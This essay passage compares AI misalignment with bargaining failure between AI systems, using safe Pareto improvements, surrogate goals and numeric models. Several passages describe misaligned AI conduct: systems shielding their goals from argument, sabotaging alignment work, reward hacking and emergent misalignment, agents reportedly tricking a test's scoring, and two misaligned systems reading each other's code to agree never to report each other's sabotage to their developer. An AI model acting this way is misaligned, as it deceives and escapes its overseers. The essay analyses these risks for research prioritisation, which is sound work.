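People who set u close to zero often argue not only from instrumental convergence but also that valuable futures are rare among the possible uses of matter and energy, so a system that wasn't aiming at anything we value would be very unlikely to produce one by accident.

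MacAskill and Assadi point out that this reasoning looks at which futures are possible, when what matters is which are likely. Almost every way of arranging metal fails to produce a working car, but General Motors still produces working cars. An AI system trained on human writing doesn't pick its goals at random, so its goals might include some things people care about, though perhaps in a distorted form.

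Even a system with goals we find pointless would probably produce some valuable things. A paperclip-maker, for example, needs science and engineering. If knowledge is good in itself, or if it is good for such a system to get what it wants, u is above zero. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone who wants books only for the information in them will end up with fewer than someone who loves owning books. A system that values knowledge only as a means would likewise stop learning once it knew enough to make paperclips.

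The systems might also have lives that matter, though philosophers still disagree about whether a computer program can feel anything. Some systems might be happier than any human, and others might be servants that suffer, so their welfare could raise u or make it negative.

Intuitions about whether humans should stay in charge differ widely too. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about, even if those successors thought hard about morality and did nothing that people would find offensive. On the "Worthy Successor" view, which the writer Dan Faggella defends, a great future has to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in control. Both sides want to prevent an obvious catastrophe, but they would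 give very different values of u for a thoughtful, peaceful AI civilisation.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask who would reach the same moral views after careful reflection under good conditions. If almost nobody would, even a future under human control would be worth little by any one person's considered standards, so a takeover would destroy less value. If humans, aliens and AI systems would mostly agree, u could be well above zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both of these possibilities more plausible than the common assumption that humans would agree with one another but not with AI systems. They think that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same specific moral view, and that anything strong enough to do so, such as much better arguments for the correct view, might persuade AI systems as well.

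This is a reason to doubt that u is exactly zero, but only a weak reason to think it is high. Agreement requires the systems to reflect on their goals and be willing to change them. A system that wants paperclips has a reason to protect that goal from any argument that might change it. MacAskill and Assadi make the same point about human dictators, who might avoid moral arguments because those arguments would convince them.

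Unlike extinction, a civilisation of misaligned systems would probably also keep aliens out of this part of the universe. If that civilisation were worthless, the whole value of the future would be lost, whereas a war that left nobody alive might destroy only a quarter or a half of it, because aliens could settle here instead.

Anyone unsure how good a misaligned future would be can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a peaceful misaligned future is worthless, a 20% chance that it is half as good as an aligned one, and a 10% chance that it is as bad as an aligned one is good. Then u is 0, just as it is for someone certain that such futures are worthless. If the 10% moved from the bad case to the worthless one, u would be 0.1. These changes affect the size test much less than the surveys' disagreement over the chance of catastrophe does.

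### Are wars between misaligned systems neutral?

Some people hold that wars between misaligned systems don't matter morally. If system A wants paperclips and system B wants staples, it makes no difference to us whether either gets what it wants. If they fight, each may destroy the other's stock or threaten to fill a galaxy with whatever the other hates most. But the opposite of a worthless goal is presumably worthless too, so nothing of value is lost and d_M in the model would be zero.

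The reasoning works for that example, but it depends on three assumptions:

- Neither system's goals include anything we care about. A future with one aligned system and one misaligned system breaks this assumption. So does a near miss, in which a system has almost the right values. It might insist on keeping humans alive, for instance, but not care whether they are happy. An enemy could then threaten those humans to get at it.
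- Nobody who matters gets hurt in the fighting. If the systems can suffer, or if they build workers and soldiers that can, their wars could be terrible even if their goals are pointless.
- Humans have already lost everything they could lose. Two misaligned systems that went to war while people still controlled most of the Earth could kill those people.

The claim also must be consistent with the value someone gives to misaligned futures. If a peaceful misaligned civilisation is half as good as an aligned one, a war that wipes it out destroys half the value of an aligned future, so d_M is 0.5. People who think AI successors would have worthwhile lives should therefore worry more about wars between them. People who think those lives are worthless can ignore the destruction, but not any suffering the war creates.

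Clifton et al. point out that some wars that are dreadful for us may not be costly to the AI systems that fight them, so these wars may not be bargaining failures. If two systems wreck the Earth and neither would have preferred any available settlement, misalignment caused that loss, and it belongs in u.

So d_M is probably small on average if most misaligned systems have thoroughly alien goals and no feelings, but it could be very large if near misses are common. This doesn't affect the size test, which leaves out d_M.

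### If futures are either near-best or near-worthless

Much of the argument for putting existential risk first has relied on the simpler assumption that the future will be either extremely good or worth almost nothing, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. In their precise version, very little probability lies between these two clusters of outcomes, and nothing we do can move the future outside them.

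Dichotomy makes the size test much simpler. A misaligned takeover belongs in the worthless cluster, so u is 0. A bargaining failure between aligned systems either ruins the future completely or makes almost no difference, so wasting a fifth of all resources can only be a small loss. Futures worse than nothing don't occur, so d_A can't be greater than 1. Bargaining failure is then the larger problem only if aligned systems are more likely to ruin the future by failing to agree than systems are to be misaligned.

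An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose m is 5%. In aligned futures, there is a 1% chance that a war destroys everything, an 8% chance that rivalry wastes a tenth of all resources, and a 1% chance that 5% of resources go to carrying out threats, which have a weight of 100. In that last case, the total is 0.95 − 5, or about −4, so the loss is about 5. For the comparison without Dichotomy, let u be 0.3.

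| Loss | With Dichotomy | Without Dichotomy |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, m(1 − u) | 5% | 3.5% |
| War between aligned systems | 1% | 1% |
| Waste | 0 | 0.8% |
| Executed threats | 1% | 5% |
| All bargaining failure, b_A·d_A | 2% | 6.8% |

The ranking reverses mostly because executed threats can make the future far worse than extinction. If they could only reduce its value to zero, the loss from bargaining failure would be 2.8% without Dichotomy, and misalignment would still be the larger problem. Allowing for futures of middling value narrows the gap between the two problems but doesn't close it.

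MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy after considering three arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually become near-best. They reply that an immortal dictator could steer society almost anywhere. Another is that value has a low ceiling, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But they find it implausible that badness has a floor, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. Without a floor, futures could be anywhere from slightly bad to appalling.

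The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that only a civilisation devoted to them would have much value. The evidence for this is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But in MacAskill and Assadi's informal polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim, but they argue that it wouldn't establish Dichotomy even if it were true. Different groups could divide up space, and only some might use their share in the best way. The future could then have any value between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much each group controlled. The same applies if aligned and misaligned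 systems divide the future between them and humans keep, for example, a third of the stars.

If u is set at zero because only the best uses of resources count, then a future in which people stay in charge and live comfortable suburban lives across the galaxies is also nearly worthless. Alignment would then save much less than it seems to, and a threatener who looked for the worst possible harm would need only a tiny share of resources to outweigh the remaining value.

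## Comparing what extra work on each problem can achieve

Most of the harm in the worst bargaining failures comes from what the parties do after talks break down. Researchers could therefore reduce the harm by making breakdowns less destructive, even if the parties still fail to agree. Safe Pareto improvements are the most developed proposal for doing this. The value of extra bargaining work depends heavily on whether these improvements would work, and on whether AI systems would use them even without that extra work.

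### Leaving the army at home

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each country's parliament appoints a commission, which can send an army to demand the desert or keep the army back to defend the country's borders. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what they will do.

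Suppose both parliaments change the instructions. Each commission must now leave the army at home and may send only the country's leader to make a demand. It must also treat a clash between two leaders as being as bad as a war, perhaps because its parliament will cut its pay equally for either. The commissions' choice has the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands, but demands that would have led to war now lead only to an argument between two leaders in a desert.

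In general, let G be the original game, Π(G) the outcome when the delegates play it, and u the payoffs to the parties they represent. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every party,

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty

Because of this certainty, nobody has to estimate how likely war was or who would have won the desert. An equal split lacks this advantage, since a country that expected the other to back down would reject it.

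Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption fails if a commission only pretends to dread the argument in the desert, because it will then demand more. For AI systems, someone therefore has to give a system a particular aversion and make it last, which takes some of the same skill as alignment.

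The method also cannot remove every inefficiency. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0. If each side is equally likely to win, each expects 2, so both would prefer a guaranteed 3. No safe Pareto improvement can give them that, because whoever would have won 4 would be worse off.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method by letting the parties make payments. One version works like insurance. In the dispute over the territory, A and B could agree that if they both demand 60%, they will hand the territory to an outsider, C, instead of destroying it. A and B would still get nothing in that case, so they have no new reason to demand more or less. If C thinks there is a one in nine chance that both will demand 60%, it should be willing to pay them up to about 11% of the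 territory's value in advance.

C profits from a clash, so the scheme works only if C can't influence the bargaining. That condition is hard to meet when C is a bystander to a dispute between the world's most powerful systems.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between players made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common, but it also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. Random payoffs are a fair way to compare methods, but they don't show how often real disputes between AI systems would have a suitable fallback.

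### Threatening clouds instead of animals

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls such a goal a "honeypot" for threats.

Suppose Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Before he deals with her, Bob could build his AI system to hate simulations of clouds, an example Clifton uses. Alice would lose 10.1 units by mistreating the animals and 10 by simulating the clouds, and Bob's system gives in to either threat equally often. Alice therefore threatens to simulate clouds, because she gets the same concessions and loses less if she carries out the threat. If Bob's system refuses and she carries it out, no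 animal suffers.

If Alice doubts that the system really minds clouds, she may stick to threatening animals. DiGiovanni suggests that Bob could compensate her for that risk by having his system concede even when a threat against the clouds would be much easier to carry out. In the model, a surrogate goal could lower d_A from far above 1 to almost zero without changing how often bargaining fails.

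It is hard to get the strength of the new goal right. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the threatener and the target usually won't know exactly how attractive the two kinds of threat are. If Bob makes the aversion to clouds too weak, Alice will keep threatening animals. If he makes it too strong, he will give away more than he would have without the new goal.

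### A fallback from a doomsday device

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk has an example in which the parties still fight, but less destructively. Systems A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. If the talks fail, each will try to take over. Each submits a program to a central server to bargain on its behalf. A's program demands a 50% share of the successor's values whatever happens. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so the device goes off.

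Now suppose each system adds a clause to its program. If the other program has a similar clause and their demands still clash, the clause proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without using any doomsday devices. The programs make the same clashing demands as before, but their proposals match, so they fight without the devices. Both systems prefer this to a device going off.

Each side might still refuse to add the clause. B's device gives A a reason to keep its demand low. Once B has agreed not to use it, A has less to fear from a clash and might demand 70% instead of 50%. B can protect itself by offering the fallback only if A demands what it would have demanded without the offer. But B must then be able to tell from A's program what that demand would have been.

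A might also reject the fallback and bargain harder against any system willing to offer one. DiGiovanni answers that B can withhold the fallback from any system that does this, so A would gain nothing. This assumes that A looks closely at the terms of B's offer. A might avoid looking for fear of being exploited, and instead set its demand according to whether B uses such clauses at all.

Finally, the two might want different fallbacks. A might propose a takeover attempt without doomsday devices, while B proposes a simulated war whose result both will honour. Each prefers either plan to the device, but they must still bargain over which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever safe Pareto improvement the other side wants. That party may do less well than under its own preferred plan, but in disputes like the one over the desert it still avoids the war.

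### What the 2024 proof guarantees

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, proved that, under certain assumptions, these objections need not stop the parties. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting:

| Time | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
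| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, the two people don't meet. To avoid this, each assistant can list several fallback slots it would accept, and the two then use one that appears on both lists. The first assistant can safely list slot 3 because the second person gets a payoff of 1 from it, no more than from accepting slot 1, so the second assistant has no new reason to hold out. The same is true in reverse, so both can list slot 3.

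DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that each player is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this case. This holds even if the players' beliefs about each other are wrong. But the proof doesn't guarantee anything better, and whenever the players' interests partly conflict, they can hold beliefs that leave them at this minimum.

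The guarantee is much more useful against executed threats than against ordinary waste and destruction. If Bob and Alice used such programs, Bob would do at least as well as if he had given her everything she asked for. In aligned futures, this would rule out most cases in which d_A is greater than 1. But if A and B can divide the territory any way they like, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get none of it, which is no better than what they had left after the war.

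It also requires the parties to submit their programs at the same time and read each other's code exactly. They must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and they must choose to renegotiate whenever doing so wouldn't change their expected payoff. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments. He also acknowledges that the published procedure offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. He thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

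Reading an opponent's code may be the hardest requirement to meet, since a modern AI system doesn't have a short program that shows what it will do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a weaker requirement, that the parties can find out afterwards whether a promise was kept. This might suit disputes in which a party can still punish a broken promise, but after a successful takeover there may be nobody left to punish it.

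### How early decisions could rule the remedy out

A system can't use any of these remedies if it is already committed to never renegotiating. A developer might build in such a rule to make its system look tough, without realising that the rule excludes these remedies. The ban on changing values without human approval, described earlier, could accidentally have the same effect.

Other early decisions would leave surrogate goals available but give rivals a reason to reject them. Suppose Bob's system decides how stubborn to be after acquiring its aversion to clouds. It really does want to avoid what is threatened, so it has a reason to be careful. If Bob instead fixes its stubbornness beforehand, knowing that threats will only involve clouds, he has nothing to lose by making it very stubborn. Alice would then get fewer concessions and might go back to threatening animals. DiGiovanni thinks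 surrogate goals arguably work only if a system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

A company could make the same mistake over many years. Its managers may train their systems more aggressively now if they expect those systems to have safe fallbacks one day. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart accepts a fallback, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. He considers it an open question whether rivals would object to this. If they would, developers need to get many more things right from the start.

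DiGiovanni plans to collect such cases into a checklist for developers and AI systems. He also suggests putting good explanations of safe Pareto improvements into training data. Both measures take little work. But he says the checklist may be of little use if most of the danger comes from a general race to commit first.

### What alignment research has achieved recently

Alignment researchers can test their ideas on systems that people already use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's review of its 2025 work describes one line of research that quickly went from identifying a problem to finding a partial remedy. Researchers found that training a language model on examples of one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it malicious much more generally, which they called emergent misalignment. Later work found that examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, can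 also cause it. In another case, it arose from training examples that contained no misaligned behaviour.

The Center then led work on inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. The model learns to behave badly when asked, and is less likely to do so once the instruction is removed. According to the review, Anthropic found that the technique is effective at preventing reward hacking and the wider misalignment that follows from it.

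How much such a result lowers m depends on whether the technique still works in much more capable systems. Suppose m is 5% and this kind of generalisation accounts for a tenth of it. If the technique halved that part, m would fall by 0.25 percentage points. If the technique has only a one in ten chance of working in the systems that matter, the expected fall is 0.025 points. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason for caution, because agents from OpenAI, a leading developer, were still trying to trick the scoring of a test after this research had appeared. But the break-in is a test of inoculation prompting only if OpenAI had used the technique on those agents.

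Work on safe Pareto improvements has no comparable result yet. Its main results are theorems, and nobody can observe whether the remedy prevents catastrophic conflict until AI systems are in disputes with catastrophic stakes. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models understand the idea and whether they recommend commitments that would rule out using it. He is unsure how well the results will carry over to future systems. Alignment researchers are also unsure how well their results will carry over, but they can correct more of their mistakes along the way.

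### Staff and money

Very few people work on safe Pareto improvements. Six researchers wrote the three papers discussed above, which introduced the idea, extended it to agents with beliefs about each other, and added payments. Three of the six were at the Center on Long-Term Risk when they wrote theirs.

The Center still needed to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026, which included a year's reserves. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one researcher to study when its proposals would be safe to carry out, and a community coordinator. Only part of the new money would go to work on bargaining, because the empirical team mostly studies malicious behaviour in language models, which is alignment research.

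Alignment research is a much larger field than research on bargaining failure between AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have followed up the work on emergent misalignment, which is only one topic within alignment. The total for alignment depends on how much of AI companies' safety work we count, since training a model to follow instructions is both safety research and product development, but alignment is the larger field by any reasonable count.

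Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for alignment, because they lose customers now if their models cheat on tasks. They don't lose customers now if a model would bargain badly with another superhuman system. This difference in incentives is likely to persist, so bargaining research depends more on donors.

A field's small size doesn't guarantee that another researcher would achieve much, though. One reason to think they might is that a handful of people took the idea from an example about a desert to general theorems and efficient algorithms in about four years. Some of the remaining questions are also well defined, such as whether the published procedure can be repaired. But researchers still have to turn the theory into concrete requests to AI companies, which the Center was drafting in 2025 and planned to complete in 2026.

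A field this small is also fragile, and a single resignation or good hire could make a large difference to it. The Center's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and its research director left that August. The Center kept essential activities going but gave less priority to building a wider community of researchers.

### Leaving the research to AI assistants

People could postpone much of the work on bargaining failure until AI systems can do it. If aligned AI assistants could soon do a year's theoretical research in a week, proving a theorem today would save very little time. People can't postpone alignment research in the same way, because they need to trust the assistants first.

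Misaligned AI assistants are also less of a danger to bargaining research than to alignment research. A system that wanted to take over would have an obvious reason to sabotage work on controlling it. DiGiovanni points out that it has no clear reason to sabotage work on safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to leave every party better off, including the system. This favours having human researchers spend their time on alignment and leaving more of the bargaining theory to AI assistants.

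The case for starting now is that a developer can build a rigid demand into an AI system long before any AI assistant can explain why that was a mistake, and later research can't undo a binding commitment. DiGiovanni says that, in his group's experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts behind safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. He expects the range of tasks they can help with to grow, perhaps quickly. But people may still struggle to tell which answers to trust, because mistakes in conceptual work are hard to spot.

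Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Working out how an AI system's view of decision theory affects its willingness to renegotiate can probably wait, and DiGiovanni intends to leave that question to future assistants. Finding out which current training practices would rule out a fallback needs to be done now, since developers may adopt those practices before the assistants are ready. If only a fifth of the open questions are urgent, the case for doing more bargaining research now applies only to that fifth, and each of the first few researchers will contribute much more than the fiftieth.

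### What would happen anyway

If safe Pareto improvements are good for everyone, capable systems should discover and use them without human help. DiGiovanni agrees that they will "likely be used by default", but thinks this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely, because humans or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. Systems might also adopt them only after the first conflicts have begun.

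This admission affects estimates of both the size of the problem and the value of working on it. Suppose, for illustration, that bargaining failures between aligned systems would reduce the future's value by 10% if no system used a fallback, and that fallbacks prevent nine tenths of that loss wherever systems use them.

| Chance that systems use fallbacks by default | Remaining loss, b_A·d_A | Most that further work on adoption could save |
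|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 1.45% | 0.45% |

Someone who imagines a war between AI systems but forgets that the systems may have a fallback will therefore overestimate both the problem and the benefit of working on it. In the middle row, a project that raised the chance from 80% to 81% would save 0.09% of the future's value. That is still an enormous amount if one small team could achieve it, but there is no evidence yet of how much a team could raise the chance.

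Part of any alignment grant also pays for progress that would have happened anyway. The Center's review says that Anthropic did some of its work on inoculation prompting at the same time as the Center, so without the Center the technique might have arrived only slightly later. Companies that sell AI systems have reason to look for such methods. The fair comparison is between the alignment work that companies would neglect and the bargaining work that capable AI systems would not do in time.

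### How the work could do harm

Clifton's warning about slightly more credible threats applies to any work that makes AI systems better at keeping commitments. The following invented figures show how a partial improvement could be worse than none:

| Credibility of threats | Threats per 100 disputes | Share of targets that refuse | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 |
| Partial | 40 | 25% | 10 |
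| Complete | 60 | 5% | 3 |

A research programme that moved the world from the first row to the second would do harm, even if every advance also helped systems keep peace treaties. Even the last row is worse than the first, so the treaties would have to prevent enough harm to make up for that difference.

A fallback can also lead the parties to take more risks. In the territory game, each side made the bold demand of 60% a third of the time, and they clashed one time in nine. Suppose a fallback gives each side 20% after a clash instead of nothing. Bold demands become safer, and at the new balance each side makes them half the time. They now clash one time in four, and each side still gets 40% of the territory on average, because the more frequent clashes cancel the whole benefit of the fallback.

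If the two had continued to make bold demands only a third of the time, each would have gained about 2% of the territory. This is why DiGiovanni stresses keeping demands as they would have been without the fallback. A developer who adopts the fallback but ignores that condition could get more fights and no gain. Bystanders might do better or worse, depending on whether frequent small fights or rare large ones harm them more.

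The tools that make such agreements possible could also help AI systems collude against humans. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so two copies always cooperate. Suppose a developer's safety depends on one AI system reporting any sabotage it finds in another's work. If both systems are misaligned and can read each other's code, they can run a similar program and agree never to report each other.

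This danger comes from improving transparency and commitment between AI systems in general. Teaching a system about fallbacks increases the danger less, because the systems would still need a way to verify each other's promises. DiGiovanni also prefers correcting specific reasoning mistakes to changing how AI systems bargain more broadly, because interventions could have large and harmful side effects.

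Alignment work can also backfire. A technique that almost succeeds could produce more of the near misses that leave humans exposed to threats. A system that reliably obeys its principal will also carry out threats its principal orders. These dangers are a reason to consider bargaining when choosing alignment projects, but only a weak reason to do less alignment work, since a misaligned system can make threats too.

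### Work that serves both problems

The Center's research on malicious behaviour in language models belongs to both fields. A model that turns malicious after narrow training is misaligned and is also the kind of system most likely to hurt others deliberately. Preventing this would lower m and could reduce the harm from conflict in the misaligned futures that remain. With funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, the Center has also begun testing whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. It had not published the results when it wrote its review.

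Clifton suggests writing a manual that tells the overseers of aligned AI systems which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The manual would be meant to stop an early system from making binding commitments before anyone has thought them through, and it would not have to solve the theory of bargaining to do that. It would be useless for systems that ignore their overseers, so its value depends on alignment succeeding.

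Methods for looking inside AI systems could also help with both problems. Developers could use them to check a system's goals, and rivals could use them to check that a system will keep its agreements. But two misaligned systems could use the same methods to verify that they can trust each other, which would make collusion easier. Tools that only developers could use, on their own systems, would keep most of the benefit for alignment with less risk of collusion. They would help less with bargaining, because a rival would still need some way to verify what the developer had found.

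## Running the comparison with numbers and finding what reverses it

Nobody has measured any of the model's inputs, so every input below is illustrative. Running the model shows which beliefs the ranking depends on and how far someone would have to change them to reverse it.

### A base case

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the future is misaligned (m = 0.2), and that a peaceful misaligned future is worthless (u = 0). Bargaining fails seriously in 5% of aligned futures (b_A = 0.05) and 10% of misaligned ones (b_M = 0.1), and each failure destroys as much value as a peaceful aligned future contains (d_A = d_M = 1).

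| | Expected value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem solved | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.74 | – |
| Misalignment solved | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bargaining solved | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0.06 |

Solving misalignment is worth 3.5 times as much as solving bargaining failure. To do as much good as a unit of alignment work, a unit of bargaining work would therefore have to remove 3.5 times as large a share of its problem.

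Setting d_M to 1 is more pessimistic than it looks. If a peaceful misaligned future is worth 0, it means that conflict makes a misaligned future as bad as an aligned future is good. Someone who thinks that wars between misaligned systems destroy nothing of value would set d_M to 0, which makes the gains 0.19 and 0.04 and raises the ratio to almost 5.

Now suppose conflict is ten times as bad, because it often involves threats being carried out. With d_A and d_M both at 10, the future is worth 0.20 if neither problem is solved. Solving misalignment raises this by 0.30, to 0.50, and solving bargaining failure raises it by 0.60, to 0.80, so bargaining failure is now the larger problem.

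Making conflict even worse strengthens this result, but with these probabilities, solving bargaining is never more than six times as valuable as solving misalignment. This is because solving misalignment also prevents some conflict. In futures that would otherwise be misaligned, it lowers the chance that bargaining fails from 10% to 5%.

### Three people who disagree

**A pessimist about alignment** who gives each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument a 96% chance gets a 78% chance of catastrophe. Let m be 0.8 and u be 0. This person also thinks humans will have nothing left to lose when misaligned systems fight, so d_M is 0. The other inputs are unchanged.

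- Neither solved: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.19
- Misalignment solved: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, a gain of 0.76
- Bargaining solved: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, a gain of 0.01

On the pessimist's numbers, misalignment would cause a larger loss than bargaining failure even if bargaining between aligned systems failed half the time (0.8 compared with 0.5). Only a d_A above 16 would reverse the order.

**An optimist about alignment who expects many powers** might set m at 0.03, the upper end of Critch's estimate for a takeover by a single system. This optimist expects several systems to hold comparable power in 90% of futures. In those futures, the systems fail to agree 10% of the time if they are aligned and 20% of the time if some are misaligned, so b_A is 0.09 and b_M is 0.18. A failure between aligned systems destroys half the future's value. Humans usually keep something in misaligned futures, so u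 is 0.3. Conflict destroys all of it, so d_M is also 0.3.

- Neither solved: 0.97 × (1 − 0.045) + 0.03 × (0.3 − 0.054) ≈ 0.934
- Misalignment solved: 1 − 0.045 = 0.955, a gain of about 0.021
- Bargaining solved: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.979, a gain of about 0.045

Bargaining failure is about twice as large a problem as misalignment for this person, even though the example includes no aligned future worse than extinction. But this assumes that aligned systems fail to agree 10% of the time. If they failed less than 4.7% of the time, misalignment would be the larger problem.

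**Someone with a suffering-focused view** accepts the base case's 20% for m but expects peaceful misaligned systems to create some suffering, so u is −0.5. They think serious conflict is fairly rare, with b_A at 0.03 and b_M at 0.04. But they expect 5% of all resources to go to carrying out threats when it happens, and they count each unit of harm a thousand times as much as a unit of good, so d_A and d_M are about 50.

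- Neither solved: 0.8 × (1 − 1.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5 − 2) = −0.9
- Misalignment solved: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, a gain of 0.4
- Bargaining solved: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7, a gain of 1.6

Solving alignment alone leaves the future worse than nothing. Even so, misalignment would be the larger problem if b_A were below 0.6%, or if peaceful misaligned futures contained so much suffering that u was below −6.5. It would also be larger if systems had a 95% chance of using fallbacks by default and those fallbacks prevented nine tenths of the loss from conflict.

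A person who counts only suffering can't use this scale, because a peaceful aligned future would have no positive value to measure the others against.

### Break-even values

The next table changes one base-case input at a time, except in the first row, which changes d_A and d_M together. The last two columns give a range over which informed people might disagree, and the ratio of the two gains at each end of that range. A ratio above 1 means misalignment is the larger problem.

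| Input | Base case | Break-even | Range | Gain from solving misalignment ÷ gain from solving bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of conflict, d_A and d_M | 1 | 4 | 0.1 to 50 | 33.5 to 0.23 |
| Chance of misalignment, m | 20% | 5% | 1% to 80% | 0.21 to 9.3 |
| Bargaining failure in aligned futures, b_A | 5% | 20% | 0.1% to 25% | 10.6 to 0.77 |
| Value of a peaceful misaligned future, u | 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 1.8 |
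| Bargaining failure in misaligned futures, b_M | 10% | None | 1% to 50% | 4.6 to 2.1 |

The rows are ordered by how far the ratio moves. The ranges are judgements. For example, the 1% for m is a compromise between two forecasts from the skeptics in Rosenberg and Karger's project, a very low one for this century and a much higher, broader one for the next thousand years.

Severity ranks first only because some moral views allow futures far worse than nothing. If the worst that conflict can do is destroy everything, severity alone never reverses the base case, and the chance of misalignment matters most. People who accept that limit mainly disagree about whether b_A could be as high as m.

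Smaller changes can also reverse the ranking when combined. If m is 10% instead of 20% and b_A is 10% instead of 5%, the two problems are equally large, although neither change would be enough alone. Relabelling Critch's production web changes both numbers. Suppose that story accounts for half of the 20% for m. Counting it as a bargaining failure between aligned systems then lowers m to 10% and raises b_A to roughly 15%, which makes bargaining failure the larger problem.

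### Averages that mislead

The model multiplies the average chance of a failure by its average cost, which is accurate only if frequent failures are neither milder nor more severe than rare ones. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. Bargaining fails 9% of the time in one and 1% in the other, and the costs of failure are 0.1 and 1.9, in either order. The average chance is 5% and the average cost is 1, so the base case gives a loss of 5%. The true loss is 1.4% if the frequent failures are the mild ones and 8.6% if they are the severe ones.

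In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds a similar fault in a well-known estimate of the value of preventing engineered pandemics. The estimate treats the number of future catastrophes and the number of future lives as separate quantities. Riskier futures contain fewer lives, so an estimate has to model the two together.

His main criticisms concern risks that repeat. If aligned powers face a 1% chance of ruinous conflict in each of fifty centuries, the total risk is 39.5%. A project that removed only the first century's risk would lower that total to 38.9%. The size test counts the risk from all fifty centuries towards bargaining's importance, but most projects can influence only the first few. A lasting solution, such as a joint successor that keeps the peace, would be an exception.

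Other dangers matter less for the ranking. In one version of the pandemic estimate, a $250 billion programme cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% chance per century of extinction from any cause, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else would probably kill the people the programme had saved. An unrelated danger like this would shrink the gains from alignment and bargaining in the same proportion. It weakens the case for working on either instead of, say, malaria, but it doesn't change which gain is larger.

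### When one moral view decides everything

The base case and the suffering-focused case give opposite rankings, so someone unsure which moral view is right needs a way to combine them. The obvious method is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, which means multiplying each view's score for an option by the probability that the view is correct, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

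Solving misalignment is better by 0.15 on the base case, but solving bargaining is better by 1.2 on the suffering-focused case. An 11% credence in the suffering-focused case is enough to put bargaining first. If conflict were a hundred times worse on that view, with d_A and d_M at 5,000, a credence of 0.1% would be enough.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, use "fanaticism" for cases like this, where a theory dominates someone's decisions even though they have little confidence in it. They point out that this defeats the "democratic" purpose of considering several theories. It also makes the answer unstable. A view on which peaceful misaligned futures are a thousand times as bad as aligned ones are good would favour solving misalignment by about 200. Someone who gives both extreme views a tiny probability would be choosing between the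 two problems by comparing probabilities that nobody can estimate.

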